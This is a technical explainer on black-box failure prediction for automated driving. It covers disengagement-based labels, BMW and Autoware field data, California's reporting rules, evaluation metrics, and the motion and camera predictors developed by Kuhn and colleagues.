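# Model-agnostic failure prediction for automated driving

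## What it means to predict failure from the outside

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. No such system can handle every situation, and when one fails, a person or a fallback routine has to take control. Failure prediction estimates, while the vehicle is moving, whether such a failure is near. A separate model or rule, called the failure predictor, produces the estimate, and engineers can build it in two broad ways. Internal monitoring uses the driving system's own uncertainty, or the numbers that its neural networks compute between input and output. Model-agnostic, or black-box, prediction uses the vehicle's motion, its surroundings and sometimes the driving system's outputs, but no knowledge of how the system works inside.

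Much of the work on black-box prediction comes from Christopher Kuhn, Markus Hofbauer, Goran Petrovic and Eckehard Steinbach, who between 2020 and 2022 studied recordings of BMW test cars driving themselves on roads around Munich. One recording, which Kuhn (2022) reproduces in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, covers the last three seconds before a takeover. The car is approaching a junction with a traffic light when another car cuts in from the right at the last moment and blocks the road. Automated driving ends, and control returns to the human safety driver. Engineers call this a disengagement, which is automatic if the system triggers it and manual if the driver does.

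Kuhn gives no figure for the software's confidence at that junction. Suppose it was high, and the software had found every visible vehicle and planned a clear path. A monitor that looks for uncertainty inside the software would have raised no alarm. But the camera images would still have shown a car approaching a busy junction, and a predictor trained on earlier takeovers could have given a warning if many of them had begun the same way. Steinbach described this approach in the Technical University of Munich's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021): "we completely ignore what the car thinks." The group looked for patterns in what had happened before some 2,500 earlier takeovers.

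In practice, some of the group's predictors are not entirely external, because they read results that the driving software has computed. Knowing how such software passes information along makes it easier to see which ones.

### The driving pipeline

Most driving systems work in four stages. Sensing collects camera images and often lidar point clouds, which are made by measuring distances with laser beams. Perception turns this data into a description of the scene. An object detector draws a box around each car or pedestrian and names its class, while semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, vehicle or person. Planning uses the description to produce a planned trajectory, a list of positions the vehicle should reach and the time for each. In the BMW recordings, a trajectory has 30 points covering the next three seconds, and the planner produces a new one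 ten times a second. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Errors travel down this chain. Some planning methods guarantee a safe trajectory, but Kuhn points out that the guarantee holds only if perception has the scene right. He therefore separates component-level failures, such as a misclassified object or an unsafe trajectory, from system-level failures, in which the vehicle can no longer drive safely, whichever component is at fault. A component-level failure does not always lead to a system-level one, since a detector can miss a parked bicycle without affecting the drive. There is also no obvious way to combine uncertainty estimates for single components into an estimate for the whole system. Black-box prediction of disengagements predicts system-level failures directly, without identifying the component at fault.

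In end-to-end driving, one neural network replaces the four separate stages and maps sensor data directly to steering and acceleration. The network doesn't have to produce a list of objects along the way, so an observer may have fewer intermediate outputs to read.

### Three levels of access

A failure predictor can draw on outside signals, on system outputs or on internal state.

Outside signals are the recorded motion of the vehicle (speed, steering, acceleration, rotation) and sensor views of its surroundings, before the driving software has interpreted them. Anyone who can fit a camera and a motion sensor to the car can collect them. The driving system's commands cause the motion, but a speed reading measures what the vehicle did, so it stays correct when the software has misread the scene.

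A predictor can read the driving system's outputs, such as detected objects and planned trajectories, without access to the internals of any model, provided that the manufacturer exposes them. However, these outputs are affected by the system's own errors. If the detector misses a cyclist who is visible in the camera image, the count of detected objects is one too low, and the planned trajectory may run through the cyclist's position.

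Internal state is everything the software computes between input and output. In a neural network, this is mainly latent representations, which are long lists of numbers. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) takes a latent representation of 512 numbers from VAD, an end-to-end planning network. Its comparison monitor, which has no internal access, uses only 24 numbers: nine for the vehicle's own state, three for the driving command and twelve for the planned trajectory (six points with two coordinates each). *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that collects internal signals from several modules, on the grounds that observing a single component gives only a partial view of how the full system behaves.

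Some of the Munich predictors use only outside signals, while others use system outputs. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, call the car a black box and require only its state data "and the number of detected objects", which comes from the perception system. Kuhn's 2022 thesis describes one predictor that reads only five motion quantities, another that reads camera images, and a third that reads planned trajectories. He calls the approach black-box in every case because even the trajectory predictor needs only the car's output.

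His reason for using trajectories shows that they are far from a purely outside view. He imagines a car driving towards an obstacle that the software cannot identify. In four successive time steps, the planner produces four different evasive manoeuvres while the car is still going straight. The plans visibly disagree before the car's motion changes, and this disagreement is useful because it reveals the state of the software.

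"Black box" therefore covers both observing the world and the vehicle and using the software's outputs without examining how it produced them. Advani and colleagues accurately classify the Munich work as failure prediction without internal representations, but their 24-number monitor also combines vehicle state with planned trajectory. They warn that this combination can be a problem if a study defines failure by how far the planned trajectory deviates from what the vehicle should have done. A monitor that uses the same trajectory already has one of the two things being compared, so its success may be circular. The risk is lower with speed and camera images.

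Confidence scores are hard to classify as either outputs or internals. A detector usually emits a score with every box, so an observer can read it without access to the network's internals, and Advani and colleagues count confidence statistics among a model's outputs. But the score is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, so a monitor built on it inherits any overconfidence, meaning high confidence in an output that is wrong. It therefore makes more sense to group such monitors with internal monitoring, even if they read only what the model emits.

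### Future failures and present ones

Researchers use "failure prediction" for both detecting a present failure and predicting a future one. One of Advani and colleagues' monitors detects present failures in LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. For each frame, the monitor estimates whether the mapped lanes are off by more than half a metre on average. Predicting a future failure means judging that something will go wrong after a lead time, an interval in which a driver or a fallback routine can act. Kuhn's thesis covers both tasks. One of his models marks the pixels that a segmentation network has mislabelled in the current image, a second extends those error maps up to half a second ahead, and the disengagement predictors work with lead times of up to seven seconds.

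In Hurley's interview *A Warning System for Self-Driving Cars Learns from Failures*, Steinbach argued that the car's assessment of the scene may still be completely correct seven seconds before a takeover. In some recordings, the drive looked ordinary at the time of the warning, and the next junction turned out to be crowded. A monitor of present errors would find nothing at that point, however much access it had to the car's system, because no error has happened yet. The predictor can only detect circumstances that have often come before a takeover, so its warnings are statistical, and some scenes that match the pattern will pass without incident.

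How early a method warns of failure is a separate question from whether it uses the driving system's internal signals. Michelmore and colleagues, whose experiment Kuhn summarises, used the uncertainty of a steering network to predict crashes in a driving simulator several seconds ahead. An outside predictor can also react so late that it is effectively a detector, for instance if it responds only once the car is braking hard.

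### "Introspective", and how general the method is

Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues in Munich (2020) predict failures without looking inside the driving system. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* calls the method introspective because the system "learns introspectively from its own previous mistakes". Kuhn traces the term to Daftry and colleagues, who flew a drone through a forest and trained a classifier to distinguish video recorded before crashes from video of successful flight. Before that, Zhang and colleagues had trained a classifier to recognise, from the image alone, which pictures a given vision program would get wrong.

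Even "its own" is a little loose, because a separate neural network does the learning and the driving system does not change. The word "introspective" also doesn't tell readers how much access the predictor has. Other researchers use it for monitors that do read a network's internal activations, so a reader who sees it in a title has to check what the predictor takes as input.

Kuhn and colleagues describe their method as "applicable to any self-driving system", since it needs no knowledge of the model. This is nearly true of the training procedure, because one can record any driving system, mark the stretches that ended in a takeover and train a classifier on them. However, the 2020 version also needs a count of detected objects, which an end-to-end network may not supply. Claims of generality usually concern this procedure rather than the trained predictor, which is specific to the system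 whose failures it learned from. Their predictor was trained on the failures of one BMW prototype on roads around one city, and Kuhn himself writes of system-specific failure data. If an engineer took a predictor trained on a system that regularly gives up at construction sites and moved it to one that handles them well, it would still warn at every construction site, and its training data would include no examples of whatever the better system gets wrong.

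### Measuring a predictor

A failure predictor typically produces a risk score between 0 and 1, and the car issues a warning when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of failures that the predictor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of uneventful driving that it flags.

Take ten invented recordings. Five end in a takeover, and the predictor gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The other five are uneventful and get 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The two rates then depend on where the engineer puts the threshold:

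| Threshold | Takeovers flagged | True positive rate | Uneventful drives flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

A lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, so the best row depends on whether a missed failure or a false alarm is worse. Kuhn set the threshold at 0.45 for his motion-based predictor because he considers a missed failure more dangerous than a needless warning in driving.

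To compare predictors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The ten recordings give 25 such pairs. The takeovers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each outscore all five uneventful drives, the one at 0.5 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The failure therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.88. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1.

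Many headline figures, including the "over 85%" in the university's announcement, are accuracies. Accuracy is the share of all cases, both failures and successes, that the predictor classifies correctly. In the example, the accuracy at a threshold of 0.45 is 80%, because the predictor classifies eight of the ten recordings correctly. Accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of failures among the cases. If one drive in a thousand ended in a takeover, a predictor that never warned would be 99.9% accurate.

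The Munich predictors issue a new score ten times a second, and Kuhn averages accuracy over all those moments, so one ten-second recording contributes many correct or incorrect answers. He reports that his best predictor flags over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, at a false positive rate below 15%. He measured this on a test set in which half the recordings end in failure, as in the invented example. The base rate, meaning how often failures occur, is far lower in ordinary driving. A lower base rate doesn't change the two rates or the AUROC, provided that the failures and the uneventful drives stay of the same kind, but it reduces the proportion of warnings that are justified.

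## Deciding what counts as a failure and recording examples

To train a predictor on past failures, engineers need recordings that show where the driving system failed. Test fleets have very few crashes, which would be the clearest examples, largely because a safety driver steps in first. Kuhn also argues that a car that crashes had probably stopped driving safely some time earlier, and he takes that earlier moment as the point of failure. He therefore counts disengagements as failures, while accepting that some would not have led to a crash without intervention.

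Disengagements are also cheap to collect, whereas labelling driving data by hand is slow and expensive. Test drives need a safety driver anyway, so each takeover labels the scene before it at no extra cost. The Waymo Open data set, the only public recordings from self-driving cars that Kuhn knew of in 2022, was little help to him because none of its 1,150 sequences of 20 seconds each includes an intervention.

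### Automatic and manual disengagements

A driving system disengages automatically when it violates one of its own safety requirements. Kuhn's examples are a minimum distance to other vehicles, a minimum confidence in detected objects and a minimum quality of sensor input. An automatic disengagement therefore marks a limit that the engineers had foreseen and the system detected. Predicting it is still useful because the system reacts only when it reaches the limit, while a predictor might give several seconds' warning. However, the label depends on where the engineers set the limit. If a software update lowers the required confidence, a scene that used to count as a failure may count as a success even though the car's perception has not improved.

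In a manual disengagement, the driver takes control when the system would have kept driving. Kuhn considers these failures more critical because the system missed the danger, and without a test driver nobody would have caught it. But labelling the event a failure relies on the driver's quick judgement, made without knowing what the software was about to do.

Kuhn's training data label both automatic and manual disengagements as "failure". A predictor could therefore score reasonably well by predicting the automatic ones while missing many of the manual ones. Reporting results for each kind separately would show whether the predictor adds anything to the checks already in the car.

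### Causes and label errors in a recent field test

Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, examined takeovers one by one. They drove a Volkswagen van with an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, along a suburban route with city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway. In 26 rides over four days in September 2025, the van covered 236 km in automated mode and had 30 disengagements, or about one every 8 km. All 30 were manual because the system could not detect when it was outside its limits. A remote operator stepped in five times to free the stuck van.

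An expert then reviewed the recordings and gave each event a main cause:

| Main cause | Takeovers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | The software lost an object that was still there (8) or misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | Stationary vehicles blocked the lane (6), or traffic hid another vehicle until too late (2) |
| Safety driver | 6 | The driver intervened although the car was driving safely and legally |
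| Hardware | 3 | The software lost its connection to the vehicle's controls |
| Localisation | 1 | The estimated position drifted by about 2 m |

The expert also sorted the events into five levels of severity. At the most serious level, an accident would have been highly probable without the takeover. A takeover was "precautionary" if the system misbehaved but would probably have recovered. The other levels covered traffic violations without immediate danger, deadlocks in which the car had stopped safely but could not continue, and unnecessary interventions.

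The six unnecessary interventions are label errors if "failure" means that the driving system did something wrong. In five of them, the car was approaching an object it had already detected, and in the sixth, a stop line. A predictor trained on such cases would partly learn to predict when safety drivers get nervous. At one in five, these errors are too common to ignore, although the share could be very different with another driver or a more mature system.

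Even the correctly labelled failures have little in common. In one case, the software lost track of a bus ahead and the van accelerated towards it. In others, the van waited behind a parked vehicle. Twice, the connection to the vehicle's controls failed during steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. A classifier with a single failure class has to find patterns across all of these, including hardware faults that may be impossible to predict from the scene outside. Labelling each cause separately would make the task clearer but leave fewer examples of each.

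The opposite error, a danger that nobody noticed, is much harder to count because the log contains no takeover. If the software had found the bus again before the driver reacted, the recording would have counted as uneventful driving. Small errors of this kind probably do occur at traffic lights. The van passed 312 of 316 lights without a disengagement, but it took a few misread images in a row to cause one, so isolated misreadings would not have been recorded as failures.

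The causes are also uncertain. Seegert and colleagues worked only from recorded data and describe the severity levels as subjective. They suggest interviewing drivers afterwards or recording short comments at the moment of a takeover. Saying "too close" or "just being careful" would take almost no effort and would help distinguish real failures from takeovers made out of caution.

Experts can manage to review 30 events, but reviewing thousands takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. Seegert and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Ansarinejad, Gaweesh and Ahmed used large language models to analyse the written descriptions in Californian disengagement reports. Ali, Castro and Varchetto, also in 2025, predicted the cause from the manufacturer, the location and who initiated the disengagement. Automatic classification can organise a large archive, but it can't recover a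 cause that the company never wrote down. A model that uses the manufacturer's name may also partly learn how each company writes its reports.

### What California now requires companies to report

Those Californian reports have been the main public source on disengagements since 2014. As of January 2025, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode either when a failure is detected or when safety requires the test driver to take immediate control. The definition therefore covered both automatic and manual disengagements, as Kuhn's data do.

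California dropped this requirement when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is broader than the definition in the code. If the regulator could read the rule that broadly, companies probably did not all apply it the same way, so comparisons of their disengagement rates deserve little trust.

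Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies that test with a driver on board must instead report takeovers in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which is a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Degraded performance also counts. Their monthly reports must give the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause, using categories such as software, hardware, other road users, weather and construction. Companies must include a failure even if a simulation suggests it would have ended harmlessly. The reporting duty begins 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if counted from 28 April.

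The new definition would exclude the six unnecessary takeovers in the Autoware test, since no malfunction preceded them. However, it also requires someone at the company being regulated to decide whether a malfunction caused each takeover. Some cases will remain unclear. For example, not everyone would call it a malfunction when a car is stuck waiting behind a parked van.

Companies must also report hard braking in autonomous mode on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Engineers can calculate this label from the vehicle's motion without human judgement, and it captures some events in which nobody took over. But hard braking is not always a failure, since it is the right response when a child runs into the road. Companies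 must state what kind of object triggered the braking, and the option "no recognized object" should help identify false alarms.

The standard reports don't include the video and motion data that a failure predictor needs. The California DMV can request sensor information from up to 30 seconds before a failure, but researchers training a predictor depend on a company's own recordings.

### Using a human driver as the reference

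Failures can also be defined without takeovers. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) ran a driving model on recordings of human driving and treated large differences between the model's choices and the driver's actions as failures. The model was a neural network that used front-camera video and recent speed and steering to choose a speed and a steering wheel angle four times a second.

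Let *A* be the human's steering angle and *S* the human's speed at a given moment, and let *A′* and *S′* be the model's choices. The model fails at that moment if

|*A* − *A′*| ≥ *T*ₐ or |*S* − *S′*| ≥ *T*ₛ,

where *T*ₐ and *T*ₛ are thresholds that the engineer chooses. To get an early warning, Hecker and colleagues labelled a scene "hazardous" if the model failed at any time step from the present to two seconds ahead, and "safe" otherwise. With an illustrative steering threshold of 10 degrees, a human might turn the wheel to 40 degrees in a bend. If the model chose 33 degrees, this would not count as a failure. If it chose 28 degrees, the present scene and those in the previous two seconds would all become hazardous. Since the window includes the present, a correct prediction may identify an error that has already begun.

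Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on one part and a separate failure predictor on another, then tested both on the third. They kept the training parts separate because the driving model does unusually well on scenes it was trained on, so its errors there would understate how often it fails elsewhere. On average, the model's steering angle was off by 3.66 degrees, compared with 4.15 for an earlier camera-based model, and its speed was off by 0.15 metres per second. A network could learn to predict the failures from video and past motion, which supported the researchers' initial assumption that failures are not random but occur more often in certain scenes, such as complex intersections or bad weather.

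The method provides a label for every quarter of a second of ordinary driving, without a prototype on the road. But it measures disagreement between the model and the human driver, which isn't necessarily dangerous. A human might overtake a slow lorry while the model stays behind it, and both choices could be safe. With a fixed threshold, a steering error of 10 degrees also counts the same on a motorway as in a car park, although it is far more serious on a motorway. Because the model never controls the car in these comparisons, its small errors cannot build up into a large one. Failure labels based on a planner's error share some of these problems. Disengagements are rarer and depend on human judgement, but they show what happened when a complete system was driving.

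### The BMW data set

Kuhn's recordings come from six months of test drives on urban roads and highways. They cover intersections, construction sites, all times of day, and weather from sun to snow and fog. He extracted 2,549 disengagements from terabytes of data.

For each disengagement, he kept the preceding 10 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 140 m in that time, so the cause of the takeover may still be far away in earlier footage. He then drew 2,549 sequences of the same length at random from drives without a disengagement. The data contain 10 readings a second of the vehicle's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of rotation. Together, the 5,098 sequences cover just over 14 hours of driving.

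Patterns that announce a failure often take much less than 10 seconds, so Kuhn cut the sequences into shorter, overlapping samples. His motion-based predictor worked best with samples of three seconds, or 30 readings. The first sample contains readings 1 to 30, the next contains readings 2 to 31, and the last contains readings 71 to 100. This gives

100 − 30 + 1 = 71 samples per sequence, and 71 × 5,098 = 361,958 samples in total.

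The camera version of the data set has 70 samples per sequence, from the same disengagements and the same uneventful drives.

The figure of about 362,000 makes the data set look larger than it is, because neighbouring samples share 29 of their 30 readings. Kuhn notes that the samples are strongly correlated. The overlap exposes the predictor to a pattern wherever it falls within the 10 seconds, but the number of failures is still only 2,549, and some of them probably happened at the same junctions or construction sites.

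Every sample from a failure sequence gets the label "failure", including the first, which ends seven seconds before the takeover. The project aims to warn early, so the predictor has to train on early samples. Nobody recorded when each danger first became visible, and finding that moment by hand would remove much of the advantage of using labels that need no manual annotation.

This labelling introduces a good deal of noise. Suppose a driver takes over because another car began to cut in two seconds earlier. Of the 71 samples, 51 end before that manoeuvre begins. Their labels are correct in that a takeover did follow, but the samples may look just like thousands of others labelled "success". When similar inputs have opposite labels, a classifier can do no better than give them a score in between. Some early samples do contain useful information, for instance if the automated car is already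 approaching a crowded junction, but the classifier has to learn which ones from the data alone. Engineers could reduce the noise by giving early samples less weight, though this might also make the predictor worse at long lead times.

The last samples before a takeover can already contain the driver's reaction. Drivers often take over by braking or turning the wheel, and if the log records the takeover slightly after they start to act, a model can detect it from that reaction rather than predict it. Leaving out the last half second would be a simple precaution. The driver's reaction is unlikely to explain the whole signal in the BMW data, where the cars on average begin to slow down about six seconds before a disengagement.

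### Choosing uneventful drives for comparison

A predictor learns to separate failures from whatever successes its developers provide. Randomly chosen successes are mostly ordinary driving, while takeovers tend to happen in particular places. In Kuhn's data, the cars drove much faster on average in successes than in failures, and his motion-based model came to rely on that difference. Seegert and colleagues also found that takeovers happened at lower speeds than the rest of the driving, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. That value overstates the certainty because successive speed readings from the same ride are not independent, but the pattern makes sense because so many takeovers happen near traffic lights and stationary vehicles.

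Such differences make the task easier than it is on the road. If 80% of takeovers happen at junctions but only 20% of randomly chosen uneventful sequences do, a rule that warns at every junction would flag 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes. It would be right 80% of the time on a balanced data set, even though it can't distinguish junctions that lead to takeovers from those that don't. If 80% of the uneventful sequences also came from junctions, the rule would flag 80% of both groups, and its accuracy would fall to 50%, no better than guessing.

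Engineers can avoid this by matching each failure with uneventful drives in similar circumstances. Ideally, the matching drive passes through the same place in the same direction. Otherwise, it should pass through a junction or construction site of the same type. The manoeuvre should also match, so a left turn that ends in a takeover should be compared with a left turn that goes well. Kuhn found the strongest left turns in the failure sequences and points out that left turns at German intersections are much harder than right turns.

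The two cars should be travelling at about the same speed at the start of the 10 seconds, but not necessarily for the whole sequence. Matching the whole speed profile would remove differences such as one car braking unusually early or hesitating before a takeover, which may be the signs the predictor should learn.

Good matches are easy to find on a fixed test route. The Autoware van drove the same route of up to 9.9 km on 26 rides, so a takeover at a given traffic light could be compared with as many as 25 other passes through the same place, most of them uneventful. On varied routes like BMW's, some failures may have no close match, and leaving those failures out would remove the most unusual cases from the data.

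If junctions are more dangerous for a driving system, a predictor trained only on matched pairs cannot learn this, because junctions are equally common among the failures and successes it is trained on. A sensible compromise is to train on both random and matched successes and report results for each group separately. Results for the random group show how well the predictor recognises risky places, and results for the matched group show whether it can tell a dangerous pass through such a place from a harmless one.

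## Training a predictor on recorded failures

Once every recording is labelled "failure" or "success", training a failure predictor is an ordinary classification problem. A neural network takes in a few seconds of driving and returns a number between 0 and 1, which Kuhn treats as the probability of an upcoming disengagement. Training adjusts the network's weights so that this number rises for samples from failure sequences and falls for samples from uneventful ones.

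The predictor's task is easier than the driving system's. The driving system has to find a safe way through a crowded junction, while the predictor only needs to recognise that this particular system often fails at such junctions. Hecker and colleagues trained three predictors for their camera-based driving model, each with a different threshold setting for what counted as a failure, and similarly concluded that failures were easier to predict than correct driving decisions.

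Kuhn trained separate predictors on the motion, images and planned trajectories in the BMW recordings, and averaged their outputs. For each predictor, he used 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing settings such as network size, and 10% for testing. For the motion and image predictors, the test set contained 255 sequences that ended in a disengagement and 255 that did not.

### Vehicle motion

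The smallest predictor reads five signals: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and rate of rotation. At ten readings a second, a three-second sample contains 150 numbers. Kuhn rescales speed to between 0 and 1, and the other four signals, which can be negative, to between −1 and 1. Otherwise a signal could have more influence just because its unit produces larger numbers.

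The predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time, updating a running summary as it goes. Learned "gates" control how much of the old summary it keeps and how much of the new input it adds, so an early event can still affect the final result.

Kuhn's version has two LSTM layers with 40 nodes each, which process every sample both forwards and backwards. The backward pass uses only past data, because the car has already recorded all 30 readings. Three more layers turn the result into scores for "failure" and "success" that add up to 1. The network has about 20,000 adjustable weights and takes 3.8 milliseconds per prediction. Larger versions did no better, so the data probably limits performance more than the network does.

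Averages of the five signals already show a difference between the two groups. Average speed hardly changes over the ten seconds in uneventful drives, but drops noticeably in the last three seconds of failure sequences. The rate of rotation also fluctuates more before a disengagement, which fits Kuhn's expectation that the car drives more erratically in difficult situations.

Kuhn trained the network once for each of five sample lengths to find out how much driving it needs in each input. "Smoothed" results use an average of recent predictions.

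| Sample length | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, smoothed | AUROC, raw | AUROC, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 68.9% | 69.5% | 0.745 | 0.757 |
| 2 s | 70.0% | 70.1% | 0.757 | 0.766 |
| 3 s | 75.9% | 78.2% | 0.826 | 0.846 |
| 4 s | 73.4% | 73.3% | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| 5 s | 73.9% | 74.2% | 0.797 | 0.801 |

Three-second sequences worked best, and Kuhn used this length for all his later predictors. One second may well be too short to show a car slowing down and then hesitating. But smoothed accuracy rises by eight points between two and three seconds and then falls by five points at four seconds, which is odd if length alone makes the difference. Kuhn trained only once per length, so some of the advantage could be luck. He also compared the lengths on the same test sequences that he used for the headline figure, which slightly favours whichever length came out ahead.

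At a threshold of 0.45, the three-second version flags 80% of the failure samples. Its accuracy is above 75% seven seconds before a disengagement, which is the time of the earliest possible prediction from a ten-second recording. Accuracy improves during the last three seconds.

Kuhn then removed one signal at a time and retrained the network. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points without the rate of rotation, by 4.1 without speed, by 4.1 without steering angle, by 3.7 without sideways acceleration and by 2.7 without forward acceleration. He concludes that the predictor needs all five signals.

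These losses are larger than one might expect, given that the signals overlap and a network could in principle reconstruct a missing one from the others. Forward acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, and in a steady turn, sideways acceleration is roughly speed multiplied by the rate of rotation. Kuhn's explanation for the rate of rotation is that its fast variations are part of the pattern the network detects, and a reconstruction could easily lose them. The ranking of the signals means little, because the gap between 4.3 and 4.1 points corresponds to about one test sequence out of 510.

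### From raw predictions to a warning

The motion signals contain noise. An uneven road can briefly move the steering, for example, and with ten predictions a second a single odd reading could set off an alarm. Kuhn therefore averages the most recent 30 predictions. If *P*(*t*) is the raw probability at step *t*, the smoothed probability is

*P*ₛ(*t*) = [*P*(*t*) + *P*(*t* − 1) + … + *P*(*t* − *n* + 1)] / *n*, where *n* = min(*t*, 30).

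The minimum applies at the start of a drive, when fewer than 30 predictions exist. Each raw prediction uses three seconds of driving, so the smoothed value can depend on almost six seconds of readings.

In a hypothetical drive, the first 30 raw probabilities are 0.20, except the tenth, which jumps to 0.95 when the car hits a pothole. From the 31st prediction on, the car is approaching a blocked junction and the raw probability stays at 0.80.

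| Prediction | Raw probability | Smoothed probability | Warning at 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.95 | 0.275 | No |
| 30th | 0.20 | 0.225 | No |
| 35th | 0.80 | 0.325 | No |
| 40th | 0.80 | 0.400 | No |
| 42nd | 0.80 | 0.440 | No |
| 43rd | 0.80 | 0.460 | Yes |

At the 43rd prediction, the average covers 17 values of 0.20 and 13 values of 0.80, which gives (3.4 + 10.4) / 30 = 0.46. Smoothing prevents a false alarm at the pothole, but it also delays the real warning by 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 17 metres. Averaging over fewer predictions would shorten the delay but allow more false alarms.

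This delay is probably more harmful than Kuhn's accuracy figures indicate. In his test set, the label stays the same throughout each ten-second sequence, so averaging over time can remove errors without making the predictor late. On the road, a drive is uneventful until something goes wrong, and the predictor has to detect that change.

### Low speeds and left turns

Kuhn compared the driving in correctly and incorrectly classified sequences. Among the uneventful drives, the car's average speed was almost twice as high in the correctly classified cases as in the false alarms. Among the failures, the car was more than 50% faster in the cases the predictor missed than in those it caught. He concludes that the predictor learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure.

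Because of this shortcut, the predictor is likely to raise a false alarm when the car is crawling in a harmless queue and to miss a failure on a fast road. The false alarms are mainly annoying, but the missed failures are a much bigger problem because at high speed the driver has less time to react and a collision does more damage.

The predictor was wrong mostly when the car was turning left, whether or not the sequence ended in a disengagement. When it was right, the average steering angle was close to zero. A car turning left in Germany usually has to cross the path of oncoming traffic. None of the five signals shows whether another car is coming, so two left turns can look identical in the motion data even if one leads into an occupied lane.

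Advani and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2026, in monitors that predict when a planner's heading will differ from a human expert's. A monitor that read only the driving command reached an AUROC of 0.795, because such disagreements are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Every monitor they tested performed close to chance when only strongly curved trajectories were compared. Recognising the difficult manoeuvre was enough for a good overall score, as it is for a rule that warns at every junction. Kuhn gives no separate AUROC for turns, but his predictor has trouble with left turns, which suggests that it also relies partly on recognising difficult manoeuvres.

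### Camera images

Images show the traffic that the motion signals leave out. They also contain far more data, and a predictor that runs ten times a second cannot easily process 30 full images each time. Kuhn borrowed a form of compression from Arguing Machines, an earlier method that compares the steering of two driving systems. He takes four greyscale images from the front camera, one from the present and one each from one, two and three seconds ago, and subtracts each image from the one after it:

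*D*(*t*) = { *I*(*t*) − *I*(*t* − 1 s), *I*(*t* − 1 s) − *I*(*t* − 2 s), *I*(*t* − 2 s) − *I*(*t* − 3 s) }.

Here *I*(*t*) is the image at time *t*, and the subtraction works pixel by pixel. If a pixel had a brightness of 80 a second ago and has 200 now, its difference is 120. Patches of road or sky that look the same in both images have differences close to zero. Kuhn stores the three difference images as the red, green and blue channels of one picture, so colour indicates when something changed.

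In the recording of the car that cuts in at a junction, the first difference image shows the approaching traffic lights. The other car appears as a pale patch in the next image and blocks the road in the last. A single image of 224 by 224 pixels contains the whole sequence.

Because of this format, Kuhn could use existing image networks. He chose four already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The early layers of such a network respond to edges, corners and simple shapes, which are just as useful for traffic scenes. Kuhn replaced the final layer with one that distinguishes "failure" from "success" and retrained only the later layers. Retraining the whole network on so few failures would risk overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. He also randomly rotated, shifted and cropped the training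 images to make memorising harder.

| Predictor | Layers retrained | Accuracy | AUROC | Weights | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion LSTM | all | 78.2% | 0.846 | 0.02 million | 3.8 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 20 of 53 | 81.0% | 0.887 | 3.5 million | 59.9 ms |
| AlexNet | 5 of 8 | 83.5% | 0.905 | 61.0 million | 56.2 ms |
| ResNet18 | 10 of 18 | 82.3% | 0.906 | 11.7 million | 53.9 ms |
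| ResNet50 | 10 of 50 | 83.6% | 0.917 | 25.6 million | 59.5 ms |

All four image networks beat the motion predictor, and the best of them, ResNet50, correctly flags over 82% of disengagements seven seconds ahead. Their advantage is largest when the takeover is more than three seconds away, which makes sense because a crowded junction is visible before the car has to react to it. The choice of network matters much less than the choice of input. AlexNet, from 2012, is only 0.1 points less accurate than ResNet50.

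Kuhn expects that more layers could be retrained if more recorded failures were available. According to TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, one vehicle's failure can help train the predictor for the whole fleet because the recordings are stored centrally.

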